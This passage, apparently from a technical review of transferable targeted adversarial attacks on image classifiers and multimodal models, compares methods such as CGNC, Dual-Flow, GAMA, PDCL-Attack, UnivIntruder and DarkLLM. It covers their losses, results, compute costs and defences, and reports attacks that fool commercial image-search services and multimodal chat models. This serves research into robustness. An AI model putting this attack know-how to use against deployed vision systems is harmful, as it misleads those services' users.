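Dual-Flow has the highest average with both surrogates, and its lead over CGNC is even larger on robustly trained networks. Its biggest gain over CGNC in the table is 34.6 points, for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152. It gains nothing over CGNC from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. 2D-TGAF does slightly better than Dual-Flow on that pair and from Inception-v3 to VGG-16. Dual-Flow's averages are nearly the same on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at 72.95% and 70.90%.

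Dual-Flow succeeds less often than CGNC on the surrogates, by 6.0 points on Inception-v3 and 3.5 on ResNet-152, so it evidently fits them less closely. The choice of surrogate also matters less for Dual-Flow. On DenseNet-121, GoogleNet and VGG-16, CGNC averages 55.6% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 70.4% with ResNet-152, a difference of nearly 15 points, while Dual-Flow averages 74.2% and 75.7%. This would make sense if most of Dual-Flow's pattern came from Stable Diffusion's learned representation of the target, and the surrogate only helped to fit that pattern into the budget.

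#### Condition, pretrained weights or size

Dual-Flow and CGNC use the same phrases and the same kind of encoder, so the text condition alone can't explain Dual-Flow's lead. One plausible explanation is that Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of images, so its weights may supply realistic target features that CGNC has to learn from the surrogate. Another is that Stable Diffusion is a far larger network than CGNC's and runs twelve times for each image, which makes it slower but gives it more capacity.

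The pretrained weights would explain the reduced dependence on the surrogate and the high success of the perturbations on their own. They would also explain why Dual-Flow can work with 400,000 training examples (50,000 steps with eight images each), while CGNC is trained on nearly 13 million photographs.

But capacity also seems to matter. Dual-Flow gains much less than CGNC from masked fine-tuning for a single class, reaching an average of 76.8% from Inception-v3 and 73.2% from ResNet-152. (Chen and colleagues list 76.12% for ResNet-152, but that average includes the white-box result.) Its lead over CGNC shrinks from 21.2 to 6.8 points with Inception-v3 and from 12.4 to 4.4 with ResNet-152. A small network can therefore come fairly close to Dual-Flow when it targets only one class, so part of Dual-Flow's advantage may be that it has enough capacity for eight. Masking could also explain some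 of CGNC's improvement, as it does in 2D-TGAF.

The pretrained weights aren't sufficient. The version trained with noise at random times has the same pretrained weights, phrases and size as the full one, but reaches only 33.0%, far below CGNC. Chen and colleagues' training method makes the diffusion model useful for the attack.

Chen and colleagues report no experiment that separates the effect of the pretrained weights from that of the network's size. Training the same network from random weights would do so, though it might need many more examples to learn anything. To test the effect of the text condition, an experiment could keep the pretrained weights and replace each phrase with a meaningless code, such as "class 3". If the attack's success rate hardly fell, the network would be learning its targets mainly from the surrogate, whereas a sharp fall would mean that much of the success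 came from the link between the phrase and Stable Diffusion's knowledge of the target.

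## CLIP in the training loss, CLIP as the surrogate, and written instructions

CGNC and Dual-Flow use text to name the target class, so the attacker needs a phrase or its stored embedding each time the generator targets a class. Text can also form part of the training loss, turn CLIP into a surrogate, or serve as a full instruction describing the attack.

| Use of text | Examples | Is text needed after training? | Is the attack targeted? |
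|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that names the class | CGNC, Dual-Flow | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the training loss | GAMA, PDCL-Attack, GACRS | No | No, in the main results |
| Class names that turn CLIP into the surrogate | UnivIntruder | No, but each new target needs a new perturbation | Yes |
| Written instruction | DarkLLM | Yes, for each new perturbation | Depends on the instruction |

### Text in the loss: GAMA

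*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) is designed to attack pictures that show several objects, as most pictures outside ImageNet do. Its surrogate is a multi-label classifier, which lists every object it recognises in a picture. The generator receives only the photograph, and CLIP is used only during training.

Before training, the attacker writes a phrase such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" for every pair of classes that appears together in at least one training picture, and stores CLIP's embeddings of these phrases. For each picture, the attacker draws some of the embeddings at random and picks the one least similar to CLIP's embedding of the picture. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, the chosen phrase might be "a photo depicts car and bicycle".

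Write $z$ and $z'$ for the surrogate's features of the clean and perturbed photograph, $v$ for CLIP's embedding of the clean photograph, $u$ for the chosen text embedding and $K$ for the length of these vectors. The generator minimises

$$L = \cos(z,z') - \frac{1}{K}\|v-z'\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\Big(\|z'-u\|^2 + \max\big(0,\ \alpha-\|z'-z\|\big)\Big).$$

The cosine term and the last term move the perturbed photograph's features away from the clean ones. The second term moves them away from CLIP's image embedding, and the third moves them towards the unrelated text. The attack is still untargeted, because the text changes from one photograph to the next. Aich and colleagues measure how far the victim's accuracy falls, but don't check whether the victim predicts a car and a bicycle.

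In the third term, the vector $z'$ comes from the surrogate and $u$ from CLIP. The two networks were trained separately, so the direction that means "car and bicycle" in CLIP need not mean the same in the surrogate. As with CGNC's phrases, applying the same rotation to all of CLIP's embeddings before training should hardly change the results, because the attacker would still pick the same phrases. The text's meaning therefore affects which vector the attacker picks, but probably not what that vector does to the picture.

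Aich and colleagues trained generators on two sets of everyday photographs, Pascal-VOC and the larger MS-COCO, and tested them on six ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy (%) after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Their average accuracy without an attack is 73.8%. TAP and BIA are earlier generators that use the surrogate's intermediate features without CLIP, and BIA's loss is the cosine term alone.

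| Training pictures | Surrogate | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-VOC | VGG-19 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 19.6 |
| Pascal-VOC | ResNet-152 | 43.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
| Pascal-VOC | DenseNet-169 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 26.1 |
| MS-COCO | VGG-19 | 17.1 | 24.4 | 19.8 |
| MS-COCO | ResNet-152 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| MS-COCO | DenseNet-169 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 12.0 |

GAMA beats BIA by 11 to 16 points when trained on Pascal-VOC. With MS-COCO the lead ranges from under 2 to 20 points, and TAP does better than GAMA with VGG-19. Some of these differences may come from the choice of layer rather than from CLIP, since GAMA has to use a layer whose output is the same length as a CLIP embedding. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the Pascal-VOC generator also lowered the average score of four object detectors from 0.594 to 0.121 on a scale from 0 to 1, while BIA lowered it to 0.264.

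Aich and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the loss removed and found that adding the text term strengthened the attack. They didn't try replacing the text embeddings with random vectors, a test that would show whether the words matter.

*Generative attack in complex real world scenarios* criticises how earlier work used CLIP's text encoder, and its criticisms closely fit GAMA's design. The first is that random sampling introduces bias. The "unrelated" phrase is only the least similar of those drawn, so after a poor draw it can still have something in common with the photograph. The second is that the phrases cover only two categories per scene, although a street scene may contain a dozen. GACRS groups its texts to address both problems.

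### Learned prompts: PDCL-Attack

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that GAMA's mixture of surrogate and CLIP features can get in the way of training. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who designed C-GSP.) Their method, PDCL-Attack, keeps the two kinds of features apart. One term of the loss lowers the cosine similarity between the surrogate's features for the clean and perturbed photograph, as in BIA. The other uses only CLIP:

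$$L_{\text{PDCL}} = \|\phi'-\tau'\|^2 + \max\big(0,\ \alpha-\|\phi'-\tau\|\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 1 .$$

Here $\phi'$ is CLIP's embedding of the perturbed photograph, and $\tau$ is the text embedding of its true class. For $\tau'$, the attacker draws 16 class names at random and uses the text embedding of the one least similar to the clean photograph. The loss moves $\phi'$ towards $\tau'$ and away from $\tau$, so the attacker needs a label for every training photograph.

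The push may do very little. All the vectors have length 1, so

$$\|\phi'-\tau\|^2 = 2-2\cos(\phi',\tau),$$

and the distance is below the margin of 1 only if the cosine exceeds 0.5. CLIP usually gives a photograph and a matching phrase a cosine of about 0.3, which is a distance of 1.18. The second term would then be zero for most photographs from the start, and the true label would hardly affect training. The main ablation doesn't remove this term by itself, so it can't settle the matter.

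Unlike GAMA, PDCL-Attack also passes the perturbed photograph through CLIP's image encoder. The generator learns from CLIP's gradients as well as the surrogate's, so CLIP is in effect a second surrogate. An attack on CLIP's image embeddings without any text would show how much of the gain comes from this second surrogate.

PDCL-Attack also replaces the prompt "a photo of a" with 16 trainable vectors in front of each class name. Before training the generator, the attacker trains these vectors on 16 photographs per ImageNet class to improve CLIP's classification. They raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 71.9%.

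Yang and colleagues trained every generator on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. The table gives the victim classifiers' accuracy after the attack, in per cent. The middle column shows average accuracy across nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, and the last column shows the average across eight ImageNet classifiers.

| Attack | Birds, cars and aircraft | ImageNet |
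|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 75.6 |
| BIA | 51.1 | 42.9 |
| GAMA | 48.6 | 40.9 |
| PDCL-Attack, "a photo of a" | 46.7 | 40.4 |
| PDCL-Attack, learned prompt | 43.9 | 38.6 |

In this test, using CLIP gains GAMA only 2 to 2.5 points over BIA, much less than in most of Aich and colleagues' tests. In total, PDCL-Attack leads BIA by 7 points on the specialised classifiers and 4 on ImageNet.

The ImageNet figure for the learned prompt comes from the best of three training runs. The three runs average 39.4%, about one point above the ordinary prompt, and that gap is smaller than the difference between the best and worst runs. On the specialised classifiers, the three runs average 43.8%, and the gain of nearly three points looks real.

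Yang and colleagues also tried other written prompts. The specialised classifiers had 46.7% accuracy with "a photo of a" and 47.0% with "a sketch of a", so changing "photo" to "sketch" made almost no difference. Four learned vectors lowered accuracy to 45.4%, a stronger attack than any written prompt produced but weaker than the one with sixteen vectors.

### CLIP as the only surrogate: UnivIntruder

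An attacker could make PDCL-Attack targeted by pulling every photograph towards the same phrase. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does something similar without an ordinary classifier. The attacker has CLIP, the names of the victim's classes, and a public collection of labelled pictures from other classes. For attacks on ImageNet classifiers, this collection is the much larger ImageNet-21K with the 1,000 ImageNet classes removed.

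Their method, UnivIntruder, produces one universal perturbation for one target class. There is no generator, and the attacker optimises the pixel values directly, over 5,000 steps with 64 pictures each. At each step they do the following:

1. Add the perturbation to the pictures, then rotate, shift and resize them slightly, flip about half of them and blank out three rectangles in each.
2. Embed the clean and perturbed pictures with CLIP and subtract one embedding from the other.
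3. Compare this image direction with text directions that lead from the picture's own class to the target and to each of the other classes.
4. Update the perturbation to bring the image direction closer to the target's text direction than to the others, then clip it to the budget.

With $E_I$ and $E_T$ for CLIP's image and text encoders, $y$ for the picture's own class and $t$ for the target, the directions are

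$$D_x = E_I(x')-E_I(x), \qquad D_t = E_T(t)-E_T(y), \qquad D_j = E_T(j)-E_T(y),$$

where $j$ is any other class of the victim. The loss is cross-entropy with the cosines as logits:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(D_x,D_t)}}{e^{\cos(D_x,D_t)}+\sum_{j} e^{\cos(D_x,D_j)}} .$$

Each text embedding averages several templates, such as "a blurry image of a {class}".

#### Why differences, and why the other classes

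The public pictures may have something in common that the victim's pictures lack. Suppose they all have a slight blue tint, which adds a vector $b$ to CLIP's embedding. If the attacker compared the raw embedding of the perturbed picture with the target's text, part of the perturbation would go towards cancelling the tint, and that part would be useless on pictures without it. With differences, the tint cancels by itself:

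$$\big(E_I(x')+b\big)-\big(E_I(x)+b\big) = E_I(x')-E_I(x).$$

The cancellation is exact only if the tint adds the same vector to both embeddings. In practice it is approximate, because CLIP is not linear.

The other classes in the loss also help distinguish a perturbation that adds the target from one that only obscures the original object and leaves a picture of nothing in particular. In an idealised case where all class phrases are equally similar to one another and image embeddings behave like text embeddings, the image direction for the second kind of perturbation runs from the picture's own class to the average of all classes. Its cosine with the target's direction is then $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, although the picture contains nothing of the target, and its cosine with every other class's direction is the same. A loss that only raised the target's cosine would give this perturbation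 most of the available credit, whereas the full loss gives it none for favouring the target.

As written, the formula applies the softmax to the cosines without a temperature, so the target's probability stays tiny. Even if the cosine were 1 for the target and −1 for 999 other classes, the target's probability would be only 0.7%. The gradient for the target's cosine therefore never shrinks toward zero, and this cross-entropy avoids the saturation that stalls ordinary iterative attacks.

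#### Results

UnivIntruder's main results use a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice the usual one. Ten volunteers with experience in the field found most perturbations of this size perceptible, though they called only about a third of the pictures abnormal. On ImageNet, with "hen" as the target, the targeted success rate reaches 85.1% on the MobileNet family and averages 69.7% over seven families of networks. These rates aren't comparable with CGNC's 52.8% and 58.4%, which were measured at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget to 16/255 lowered UnivIntruder's rate from 96.3% to 71.1%.

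Xu and colleagues also tested other attacks on the same networks, presumably with the same budget. They fine-tuned CGNC for the target class "hen". FFT is an iterative attack that adjusts each perturbation in the surrogate's feature space. All figures are percentages.

| Victim family | FFT, from an ImageNet ResNet-50 | CGNC, from an ImageNet ResNet-50 | CGNC, from CLIP | UnivIntruder, from CLIP |
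|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.2 | 80.9 | 22.1 | 77.2 |
| VGG | 78.6 | 80.8 | 33.9 | 65.8 |
| MobileNet | 83.3 | 85.0 | 14.3 | 85.1 |
| ShuffleNet | 58.4 | 56.9 | 10.5 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet | 94.5 | 88.4 | 45.3 | 80.1 |
| ViT | 26.5 | 27.5 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Swin | 33.9 | 49.1 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Average | 65.3 | 66.9 | 28.2 | 69.7 |

UnivIntruder's lead over CGNC from ResNet-50 depends on ViT, a transformer. Without the ViT family, CGNC averages 73.5% and UnivIntruder 70.7%. The surrogate CLIP model is also a ViT, and CGNC's rate on that family more than doubles when CLIP replaces ResNet-50. UnivIntruder's advantage is more impressive when both methods use CLIP as the surrogate (the last two columns). It does far better than CGNC on every family except ViT, and it comes close to attacks that start from a classifier trained on the victim's own dataset.

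The ablations show which parts of the method make this possible. The averages below are percentages, calculated from the results on ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and ViT victim models trained on ImageNet.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 |
| Raw embeddings instead of differences | 57.8 |
| Without the other classes in the loss | 18.8 |
| Without random transformations | 5.2 |

The differences help the least of the three, and on CIFAR-10 they had almost no effect. The attack almost stops working without the random transformations, even though these are mild, with rotations of at most 5 degrees. This fits the results for iterative attacks, where varying the input also helped most.

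UnivIntruder can use other networks that link images and text in place of CLIP. It averages 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP.

The attack also does not depend on exact class names. When the attacker had only loose descriptions of the classes, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", the rates on ImageNet fell by less than five points. Pictures can also replace the words. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, text did about as well as 16 pictures per class, or better. On a set of celebrity faces, a single picture per person worked better than the person's name, and four pictures per person brought the rate above 90%. Text seems to be an easy way to find a position in CLIP's space, but it works only where CLIP has learned what the things described look like.

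Xu and colleagues tested commercial services with 100 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They report success rates of 53–84% on four image-search services and 54–80% on three multimodal chat models. They counted results close to the target as successes, along with answers that named both the original object and the target.

### Written instructions: DarkLLM

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences instead of class names, so an instruction can specify the kind of attack as well as a class. (This is a different group from the one that designed GAKer.) An attacker might request a perturbation that makes a model describe any picture as a pair of stuffed bears, or one that stops a segmentation model from finding objects.

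DarkLLM works in three stages:

1. A language model with about one billion parameters reads the instruction and writes a short reply. The reply contains a special marker for the type of attack.
2. A small network takes the language model's hidden state at that marker, the vector it has computed there, and turns it into an attack embedding.
3. A generator starts with a 3 × 3 grid of random noise, combines it with the attack embedding and enlarges it to the size of a picture. A hyperbolic tangent keeps it within the budget.

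The generator never receives the image, so each run produces a universal perturbation that the attacker can add to any image. The attack embedding enters through single-key cross-attention, as in CGNC, so any variation across the perturbation must come from the noise and the generator's other layers.

For targeted attacks, the training data pair captions with the pictures they describe. The language model reads the caption, and the loss compares the perturbed photograph $x'$ with the target picture $x_t$ in CLIP's image space:

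$$L_{\text{target}} = 1-\cos\big(E_I(x'),E_I(x_t)\big).$$

The caption doesn't appear in this loss. It plays a similar role to CGNC's phrase, but the generator has to handle a very large number of different sentences rather than eight fixed phrases. Untargeted attacks instead lower the similarity to the clean photograph. For attacks on SAM, a model that outlines objects in a picture, the loss pushes the predicted outlines towards being empty.

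When Sun and colleagues trained all the attacks together, the untargeted ones learned faster and made the targeted ones worse. They gave each type of attack its own generator, trained the targeted one first and then froze it. So DarkLLM consists of several generators that share one language model.

The targeted test used 100 pictures from the 2017 contest, a budget of 16/255 and six multimodal models that describe pictures. A judge model compared the descriptions of the perturbed and target pictures and rated their similarity from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.3 counted as successes. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

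| Attack | Perturbation | Success rate (%) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack, best version | Universal | 53.0 | 0.22 |
| DarkLLM, one billion parameters | Universal | 57.7 | 0.25 |
| DarkLLM, two billion parameters | Universal | 63.3 | 0.26 |
| M-Attack, several surrogates | Optimised for each picture | 78.5 | 0.41 |

DarkLLM beats AnyAttack, which Sun and colleagues also class as universal, but it does not beat the iterative M-Attack. The threshold for success is low. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", and DarkLLM's average score is below that range. Many of its successes may therefore be descriptions that share only a general theme with the target.

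Sun and colleagues also used another model to reword the captions, making them longer and more detailed. The average success rate on five of the six models fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 61.8%. DarkLLM can therefore follow sentences it wasn't trained on, which no published test shows for CGNC. However, the new captions described the same target pictures, so this tests new wording more than new targets.

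DarkLLM's experiments attack CLIP models, SAM models and multimodal models that produce text. They don't include conventional classifiers such as ResNet-152 or DenseNet-121, or follow the eight-class protocol, so they can't show whether a written instruction works better than CGNC's short phrase or a one-hot label for attacking conventional classifiers.

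## What each design costs in training, storage and use

A fair comparison of iterative attacks and generators needs separate figures for training computation, the number of training images, the size of the stored weights, and the time taken for each new image. Efficiency claims usually cover only one or two of these. For example, *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* describes C-GSP as more than ten times as efficient as gradient-based attacks, which presumably refers to perturbing images after the generator has been trained.

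The table compares the designs for eight target classes. "Photographs processed" counts a photograph each time the generator trains on it. "Calc." marks figures calculated from a paper's settings.

| Attack | Photographs processed in training | Different photographs needed | Networks to store | Work per perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU (iterative) | None | None | The surrogate | 600 surrogate passes (calc.), 2.3 seconds |
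| TTP (single-target) | 8 million (calc.) | 50,000, plus 1,300 of each target class | 8 generators | 1 generator pass |
| C-GSP (label) | 12.8 million, assuming ten epochs (calc.) | 1.28 million | 1 generator | 1 generator pass |
| CGNC (text) | 12.8 million (calc.) | 1.28 million | 1 generator | 1 generator pass, time unreported |
| CGNC, fine-tuned for each class | 64 million (calc.) | 1.28 million | 8 generators | 1 generator pass, time unreported |
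| Dual-Flow (diffusion) | 400,000 (calc.) | At most 400,000 (calc.) | 1 diffusion model and its LoRA weights | 12 diffusion-network passes, time unreported |

Fang and colleagues don't report running times, hardware or weight sizes for CGNC, and Chen and colleagues don't report them for Dual-Flow. Most of the comparison must therefore rely on counting passes and photographs.

### Time per image and storage

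*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* reports 2.3 seconds per perturbed image for SU and 2.6 seconds for ODI, but doesn't name the hardware. At SU's speed, the 1,000 contest images take 38 minutes, and the 8,000 trials of the eight-class protocol take about five hours. The number of surrogate passes is only a rough guide to time, since SU runs the surrogate twice at every step and is still faster than ODI. This is presumably because ODI also has to render a 3D object.

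An attacker can save much of that time by stopping early. In the same paper's tests from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit attack succeeded on 30.4% of images after 20 steps, 64.4% after 100 and 71.8% after 300, so tripling the steps from 100 to 300 added only about seven percentage points. SU did worse than the plain logit attack at 20 steps (23.8%), about the same at 100 and better at 300 (75.5%).

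Dual-Flow needs no gradients when it perturbs an image, but each of its 12 passes takes much more computation than a pass through CGNC's small generator. Without measurements, it is unclear whether Dual-Flow is faster than an iterative attack. Chen and colleagues found that success rose steadily as they added steps to the reverse flow, so here too the attacker can succeed more often by taking more time.

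Storage depends mainly on how many generators the attacker keeps. If each generator has 10 million weights of four bytes each, it takes 40 megabytes, so five generators take 200 megabytes and a thousand take 40 gigabytes. Text conditioning adds almost nothing, since CLIP embeddings for 1,000 classes take about 2 megabytes.

Generators also differ in size. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, describe how DGTA-PI builds its dynamic filters. Each such layer stores one fixed set of filters $W$ and several further sets $W_1,\dots,W_N$, and mixes the latter with weights $\alpha_i$ computed from the image:

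$$W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i W_i .$$

With $N = 4$, the layer stores about five times as many filter weights as an ordinary layer. DGTA-PI doesn't need its target pictures after training, because it keeps a running average of the pattern it extracted from them.

Fine-tuning CGNC for each class gives up its storage advantage, because the attacker must store eight complete generators. This is less of a problem for Dual-Flow, whose single-target versions can share one copy of Stable Diffusion and differ only in their small LoRA matrices. Those versions may be unnecessary, because the ordinary eight-class Dual-Flow already does slightly better on average than the eight fine-tuned CGNC generators.

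### Training for eight classes

Fang and colleagues claim that CGNC with masked fine-tuning saves more than 100 training epochs over single-target methods. CGNC trains for 10 epochs and then for 5 more for each class:

$$10 + 8\times 5 = 50 .$$

If each single-target generator needs 20 epochs, eight of them need 160, so the saving is 110.

The figure of 20 is right for TTP, but Naseer and colleagues used a random subset of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, so one of their epochs is about one twenty-sixth of a pass through the whole training set. Counting photographs reverses the comparison:

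$$8\times 20\times 50{,}000 = 8 \text{ million}, \qquad 50\times 1.28\text{ million} = 64 \text{ million}.$$

Training CGNC and then fine-tuning it for eight classes processes 64 million photographs, eight times as many as training eight TTP generators. Fine-tuning accounts for 51.2 million of these, or 6.4 million per class, which is more than six times as many as training a TTP generator from scratch.

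According to the supplement by Fang and colleagues, TTP and DGTA-PI were trained on the whole of ImageNet, but Naseer and colleagues describe TTP's training differently. If Fang and colleagues retrained TTP on the whole of ImageNet for 20 epochs per generator, eight generators would have processed about 205 million photographs, and CGNC would indeed have saved more than two-thirds of the work. The total of 160 epochs for DGTA-PI assumes that it also trains each generator for 20. Its loss and most of its training loop are the same as TTP's.

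Epochs of the same length can require different amounts of computation. CGNC and TTP perturb each photograph and an altered copy of it, so they run the generator and the surrogate twice per photograph, while C-GSP runs each once. TTP also runs the surrogate on a target picture, but an attacker could compute those outputs once and store them, because the pictures and the surrogate don't change. CGNC's cross-attention layers and DGTA-PI's dynamic filters add computation to every generator pass, and a ResNet-152 surrogate takes longer to run than a ResNet-50.

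TTP may not need all 20 of its training epochs. In Naseer and colleagues' ablation, a TTP generator trained for one epoch beat GAP and CD-AP generators trained for 20. Training for one epoch for each of eight classes would process 400,000 photographs, the same number as Dual-Flow. However, the ablation tested only one victim model, a difficult one, so one epoch may not be enough for good results against others.

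Training Dual-Flow on 400,000 photographs also takes a lot of computation. Each photograph requires 12 passes through the diffusion network, or 4.8 million in total, and half of those passes also require gradients. Fine-tuning for eight classes adds another 320,000 photographs.

### Covering all 1,000 classes

Multi-target generators have a clear advantage when there are a thousand targets. The table assumes C-GSP trains for ten epochs, as CGNC does. A surrogate pass here means running one perturbed image through the surrogate and computing the gradient.

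| Design | Networks | Photographs processed (calc.) | Surrogate passes (calc.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP, one class each | 1,000 | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| C-GSP, 50 classes each | 20 | 256 million | 256 million |
| CGNC, 200 classes each | 5 | 64 million | 128 million |

CGNC needs a quarter as many networks as C-GSP, but only half as many surrogate passes, because it also trains on the altered copies.

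These training times can be estimated very roughly in hours from a related attack, *NAT* (2025), whose generators each target one neuron inside a network rather than a class. Training one on 3.12% of ImageNet, about 40,000 photographs, took 15 minutes with VGG-16 as the surrogate. If that was a single pass through the photographs, TTP's million photographs would take about six hours per class at the same speed, or about 260 days for 1,000 classes on one machine. Five CGNC generators would take about 17 days. An attacker with many machines could train separate generators in parallel.

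Fully training a generator for each of NAT's 512 neurons was judged to take too much compute. NAT instead trains all 512 generators briefly, for a total of 128 hours, and then trains only the best 40 on the whole dataset. This shortcut wouldn't suit an attacker who needs a particular class, since that class might be among those dropped.

However, sharing a generator among target classes lowers the attack's success rate. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* recommends 10 to 20 generators for ImageNet, but with 20, C-GSP's average success rate is still 22 points below its eight-class result. Single-target generators avoid this loss because the success of each one doesn't depend on how many others the attacker trains.

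CGNC's success also falls as the number of classes grows, but Fang and colleagues report a gentler decline than C-GSP's with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With ResNet-152, CGNC still leads C-GSP by 14.71 points at 200 classes. They say that, with Inception-v3, five CGNC generators of 200 classes each are comparable to twenty C-GSP generators of 50. They seem to have extrapolated this from single generators of those two sizes, without testing all 1,000 classes. If they are right, CGNC can cover ImageNet with a quarter as many generators as C-GSP and about the same success, but that success rate would still be far below the rates for eight classes.

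### How much training data helps

Fang and colleagues report in their supplement that CGNC's success rate is about 20 points higher when it is trained on all 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set than on a quarter of them. The last quarter of the data adds 7.2 points, about as much as the second quarter, so success hasn't levelled off at the full size of the set.

The result of this experiment may reflect less training as well as less data. If Fang and colleagues kept to ten epochs throughout, the generator with a quarter of the data was trained on 3.2 million photographs, counting repeats, instead of 12.8 million. Training it for 40 epochs would show whether it needed more varied data or just more training.

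Variety in the training images may matter less for a single target, since the TTP generators that Naseer and colleagues trained on 4% of the training set still transferred well. A multi-target generator may need more examples because it has to learn several patterns, but its designers haven't tested it with TTP's small dataset and long training.

An iterative attack needs no training images beyond those already used to train the surrogate. This could decide which design to use when images are hard to collect.

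### When a generator pays for itself

Training is worthwhile only if the attacker perturbs enough images afterwards. A simple way to estimate how many is to count surrogate passes. CGNC's ten epochs over 1.28 million photographs take 12.8 million passes if only the original photographs count. A 300-step iterative attack takes 300 passes per image, so the two are equal at

$$\frac{12{,}800{,}000}{300} \approx 42{,}700 \text{ images}.$$

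CGNC also passes an altered copy of every photograph through the surrogate, which doubles this to about 85,300. The same calculation gives the following break-even points against the 300-step logit attack.

| What the attacker trains | Surrogate passes (calc.) | Break-even (images, calc.) |
|---|---|---|
| One TTP generator, one class | 2 million | 6,700 |
| Eight TTP generators | 16 million | 53,300 |
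| CGNC, eight classes | 25.6 million | 85,300 |
| CGNC, eight classes, all fine-tuned | 128 million | 427,000 |
| Five CGNC generators, 1,000 classes | 128 million | 427,000 |

The usual eight-class test, with 8,000 perturbed images, is well below most of these numbers. The logit attack needs 2.4 million passes to produce those images, less than a tenth of the number used to train CGNC. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with eight targets each, it would need 120 million passes, nearly five times the number used to train CGNC.

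CGNC's break-even point also depends on the iterative attack it is compared with. It rises to 256,000 images if the logit attack is stopped after 100 steps. It falls to 12,800 with the everywhere attack, which runs 200 steps of ten images each, and is 42,700 with SU, which makes two passes per step.

Counting surrogate passes leaves out the generator's own computation in training and in use, so CGNC's true break-even point is somewhat higher. The count is useless for Dual-Flow, because most of its computation is in the diffusion network. Dual-Flow sends an image to the surrogate six times per training photograph, or 2.4 million times in all, which would put its break-even point at only 8,000 images. The count also leaves out differences between surrogates, the computation for rendering or other image processing, and failed or exploratory training runs. For instance, Fang and colleagues compared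 five numbers of cross-attention layers and had to train each version separately.

The break-even point of 85,300 images also counts failed and successful images equally. In Chen and colleagues' averages for Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the logit attack succeeds on 3.2% of images and CGNC on 52.8%. With the computation used to train CGNC, the logit attack would perturb 85,300 images and succeed on about 2,700 of them. CGNC gets that many successes from about 5,200 images, so the break-even point falls to that number for an attacker who needs a certain number of successes and doesn't mind which images they come from. The adjustment would probably be small with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, since the logit attack came within about six points of TTP in Zhao and colleagues' direct comparison.

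## Defences, newer victim models and stricter tests

Most of the success rates so far come from ordinary classifiers with no defence. Fang et al. and Chen et al. also attacked six victim models that they describe as robustly trained, but only two of the six were trained to resist adversarial images.

### Robustly trained victims

In adversarial training, a classifier learns from perturbed images. With $\theta$ for its weights and $y$ for an image's true class, the trainer solves

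$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation of each image and adjusts the weights so that the classifier gets the image right despite it. The two adversarially trained victim models, an Inception-v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, date from the method's early years, when a single gradient step replaced the search. The Inception-ResNet-v2 was also trained on perturbations from other networks. Later methods usually take several steps per image and produce more resistant classifiers.

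The other four victims are ResNet-50 networks. The first was trained only on stylised ImageNet, and the second on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images. The third is the second network after fine-tuning on other data. The fourth was trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image. These methods make a classifier rely less on texture or cope better with noise and blur, but none of them uses adversarial examples in training.

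The table gives targeted success rates under the eight-class protocol, in per cent, with the surrogate in brackets.

| Victim | C-GSP (Inception-v3) | CGNC (Inception-v3) | Dual-Flow (Inception-v3) | C-GSP (ResNet-152) | CGNC (ResNet-152) | Dual-Flow (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarial | 20.4 | 24.4 | 54.5 | 14.6 | 22.2 | 44.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarial | 18.0 | 22.5 | 55.6 | 16.0 | 26.7 | 54.1 |
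| ResNet-50, stylised | 7.0 | 8.9 | 45.9 | 16.8 | 29.8 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-50, mixture | 33.8 | 40.8 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| ResNet-50, mixture and fine-tuning | 44.6 | 52.2 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.0 | 22.9 | 67.6 | 42.9 | 63.8 | 76.4 |

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC succeeds more often on the two mixture networks than on an ordinary VGG-16, where it reaches 63.4%. The mixture networks belong to the surrogate's own family, and their training evidently gives little protection. Averages over all six victims therefore overstate how well an attack works against a real defence. With the same surrogate, CGNC's average drops from 51.1% over all six victims to 24.5% on the two adversarially trained networks, and Dual-Flow's drops from 66.9% to 49.3%.

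Early adversarial training doesn't always help much. With ResNet-152 as the source model, Dual-Flow makes the ordinary Inception-v3 assign the target class to 69.6% of images, compared with 44.5% for the adversarially trained version. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the rates are 56.1% and 54.1%, a drop of only two points.

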